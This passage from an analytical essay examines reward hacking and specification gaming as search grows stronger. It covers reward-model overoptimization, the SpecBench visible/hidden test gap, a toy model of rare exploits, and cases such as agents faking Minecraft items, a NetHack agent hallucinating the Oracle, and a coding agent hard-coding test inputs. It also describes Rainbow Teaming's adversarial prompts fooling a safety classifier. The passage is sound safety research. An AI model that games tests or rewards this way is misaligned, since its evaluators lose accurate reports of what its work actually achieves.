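where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The true score rises until $d$ reaches $\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. For this kind of selection, the KL divergence is roughly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.6 for a million. A thousandfold increase in search therefore moves only a short way along the curve.

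Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The decline was weaker with larger proxy models. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open scoring models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

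A search that finds a crash exploit has no such curve. In transaction scheduling, the best score could jump in one step from a complete schedule's score to nearly five times that. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as arriving "often with little or no warning".

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in more recent systems. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, such as joining or grouping the tables in a database. Hidden tests combined these features, as a real query would. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

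The typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero as the search continued, and the gap at the 90th percentile, which tracks the worst runs, often grew. Stronger selection had mixed effects. The agent Codex had its largest gap with a strategy that always kept the program with the best visible score, but another agent, OpenCode, got better hidden scores with that strategy than with a tree search.

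A program can improve even as its gap widens. If it used to pass half of both the visible and hidden tests, and now passes all the visible ones and 80 per cent of the hidden ones, it is much better, though its gap has grown from zero to 20 points. Zhao and colleagues are too broad in treating the whole gap as gaming of the tests. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs is plainly an exploit, but a program whose features fail to work together may simply be badly designed.

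Stronger models also had smaller gaps on average. This is evidence against a simple link between an optimizer's strength and the size of the gap, although programming better is a different kind of strength from searching longer.

### A model with one rare exploit

A rare exploit can make more search harmful, as a simple model shows. Suppose each candidate's true value is standard normal and an honest candidate's score equals its true value. Each candidate also has an independent chance $p$, one in a million, of being an exploit that scores higher than every honest candidate. Exploits have an average true value of 0, the same as a candidate picked at random.

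A search that tries $n$ candidates returns its best honest candidate only if it finds no exploit. Searches that do find one contribute zero to the average, so the winner's expected true value is

$$(1-p)^n \times E[\max(V_1, \ldots, V_n)]$$

where $V_1$ to $V_n$ are the candidates' true values. The first factor is the chance of finding no exploit, and the second is the expected value of the best of $n$ honest candidates.

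| Candidates tried | Chance of no exploit | Best honest candidate | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 95.1% | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 | 81.9% | 4.53 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 4.86 | 1.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 13.5% | 5.00 | 0.7 |

For 200,000 candidates, the expected true value is 0.819 × 4.53, or about 3.7, where 0.819 is the chance of avoiding an exploit and 4.53 is the expected value of the best candidate that uses no exploit. Searching ten times as many candidates raises the second figure by less than half a point but reduces the chance of avoiding an exploit from 82 to 14 per cent. The expected true value peaks at about 55,000 candidates.

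The smooth decline in the averages hides sudden failures in individual searches. At 200,000 candidates, about four in five searches return something worth roughly 4.5, and the rest return an exploit.

The most important assumption is that the exploit beats every honest score. If the exploit always scored exactly 4 instead, more search would eventually solve the problem by finding honest candidates that beat it. Among 2 million candidates, about 63 honest ones would score above 4, so the exploit would almost never win. Its chance of winning would not exceed about 1.2 per cent at any search size.

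*AI Finds A Way* recounts something similar from when OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft. The agent could get the reward for an item by selecting it in the recipe book and closing the inventory before the game had filled in the ingredients. Because the item was never made, the agent could not use it to make better ones. A version trained first on the opening minutes of human games did not develop this habit. Once an agent could reliably earn the larger rewards for advanced tools, faking an item lost it more reward than it gained.

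The model also assumes that the exploit rate stays constant and that candidates are independent. In an evolutionary search, the chance that a new candidate is an exploit can rise or fall with how close its parents are to being one. The assumption of a normal distribution matters less. It makes honest progress slow, but even rapid progress would eventually be outweighed, because the chance of avoiding an exploit falls exponentially with the number of candidates. If the best honest value grew with the cube root of $n$, the peak would move from 55,000 to about 333,000 candidates, and the decline would still follow.

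How much search it takes to find a fault depends on how often candidates trigger it. Wahi makes the same point about choosing the best of many samples, where the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability in each sample and the number of samples drawn. A fault that one candidate in a thousand triggers would affect the search a thousand times sooner than the fault in the table.

### Exploits that took little search

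Feldt's false controllers appeared almost at once, which suggests that the fault was easy to find. They are therefore poor evidence that the gap between score and goal grew with more search. If one random program in 1,000 returned NaN, a first generation of 1,000 programs, the size Feldt used after the repair, would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Oved and colleagues likewise say that the scheduling exploit was "found early and cheaply", so spending more tokens on that run did not widen the gap. But running more searches is also a way to search harder, even if each one is short, and it raises the chance of picking an exploit. At a rate of three exploits in 120 runs, a researcher who takes the best program from 40 runs has about a 64 per cent chance of picking one.

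The rate may also depend on the language model that writes the programs. The repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no scheduling exploit among 118 winners. That would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time at the original rate, so the models probably differ. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash did produce three Cloudcast winners that misreported their price.

A case from the computer game NetHack suggests that some exploits do need a stronger search. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down a dangerous dungeon. Its success rate of 40 per cent was unprecedented. They then found that the agent stayed on the first level, hunted a yellow mold and ate it. This made the character hallucinate, so every monster kept changing its appearance at random. Sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted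 that as success.

Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suggested that their algorithm explored more effectively because a language model had helped to define its rewards, so it encountered rarer features of the game. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the new rewards may have led the agent towards the mold for some other reason.

More search increases the chance of finding a fault that lets a program outscore real solutions. Once the search has found one that is easy to exploit, further search may make no difference, so these cases don't show that the gap between score and goal widens steadily as search gets stronger.

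### Whether people would notice and repair the fault

Some exploits are easy to catch, which is a strong objection to treating every exploit as a serious failure. Anyone who looks at a score of 10^10 on a circle-packing problem can see that it is wrong and won't be misled by it. In the model, a check that catches 99 of every 100 exploits lowers their rate from one in a million candidates to one in 100 million, so a search can try 100 times as many candidates at the same risk.

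Filtering out absurd scores works less well when the false score is close to an honest one. One Cloudcast program that misreported its price raised the apparent advantage of evolution over independent sampling from 5 to 8 per cent, and either figure would have looked reasonable in a paper. The NetHack agent's 40 per cent was surprising but possible, and only its recorded games showed that it was false. Filtering also means that the exploits left among the top scores are those that look most like success.

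Designers can also repair the evaluator, but one repair may expose another fault, as happened with the carbon and solar-panel simulators. A possible reason follows from the model. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers an obvious fault and one in a million triggers an obscure one. A search of 10,000 candidates will almost certainly find the obvious fault but has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the obscure one. After designers repair the obvious fault, the evaluator looks sound, but a later search of 2 million candidates has an 86 per cent chance of finding the obscure one.

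*AI Finds A Way* argues that retraining AI models after each discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent unforeseen ones. This is persuasive for open-ended tasks, where nobody can list everything a good answer requires, but too pessimistic for tasks with a complete check. Oved and colleagues found no exploit among the winners of 240 runs on circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the evaluators verify the submitted answer.

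### An evaluator fooled without a crash

Rainbow Teaming, the prompt search by Samvelyan and colleagues, shows that score and goal can diverge at extreme scores even when the arithmetic is correct. A prompt's fitness was the probability, as estimated by a classifier, that the target model's answer was unsafe. The program calculated this number correctly, and it always lay between 0 and 1.

According to Samvelyan's account in *AI Finds A Way*, mutation produced text so unlike the target model's training data that the model misjudged it, which made some attacks work. The text was also unlike the classifier's training data, which led the classifier to misjudge safe answers.

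This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's first form of extremal failure, in which a learned relation breaks down outside the cases it was learned from. It also violates the assumption of independent errors, since the classifier's mistakes became more common in the region that the search favoured. The account doesn't include error rates for different stages, so it cannot show how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell or whether a shorter search would have avoided the problem.

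A similar failure occurred at OpenAI when Paul Christiano's team accidentally overtrained a language model to produce text that a second model rated as positive. Outside testers found that the model steered every story they tried towards a wedding party. Christiano suggested that a weak sentiment model might be more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Weddings are reasonable happy endings, so the second model's high ratings for them may have been nearly right for ordinary stories and led to absurd results only when training pushed every story towards the maximum rating.

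### The value of anecdotes as evidence

Much of the evidence for a widening gap comes from stories that researchers chose because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues call their selection from 90 submissions a "greatest hits" collection. *AI Finds A Way* presents 26 accounts. Sixteen are new and first-hand, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public descriptions. It does not count the searches that found no exploit, so, like Lehman and colleagues' collection, it cannot show how often searches find one.

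One well-documented case can still show how a failure happens. Lehman and colleagues also warn against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once someone has explained it. The faults in these stories look obvious partly because the researchers have already found them.

The collections probably also contain too many sudden jumps and too few gradual declines, because surprising cases are more likely to be included. A controller that gets a perfect score by returning NaN makes a better story than a search whose winners become 5 per cent worse over a month. The collections may understate how common faults are as well, since many bugs go unreported.

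A better test would run many searches of different lengths on the same task, check every winner against the goal, and record how many candidates each search tried before its first exploit. Oved and colleagues' audit comes closest, but all its runs had the same limit on iterations.
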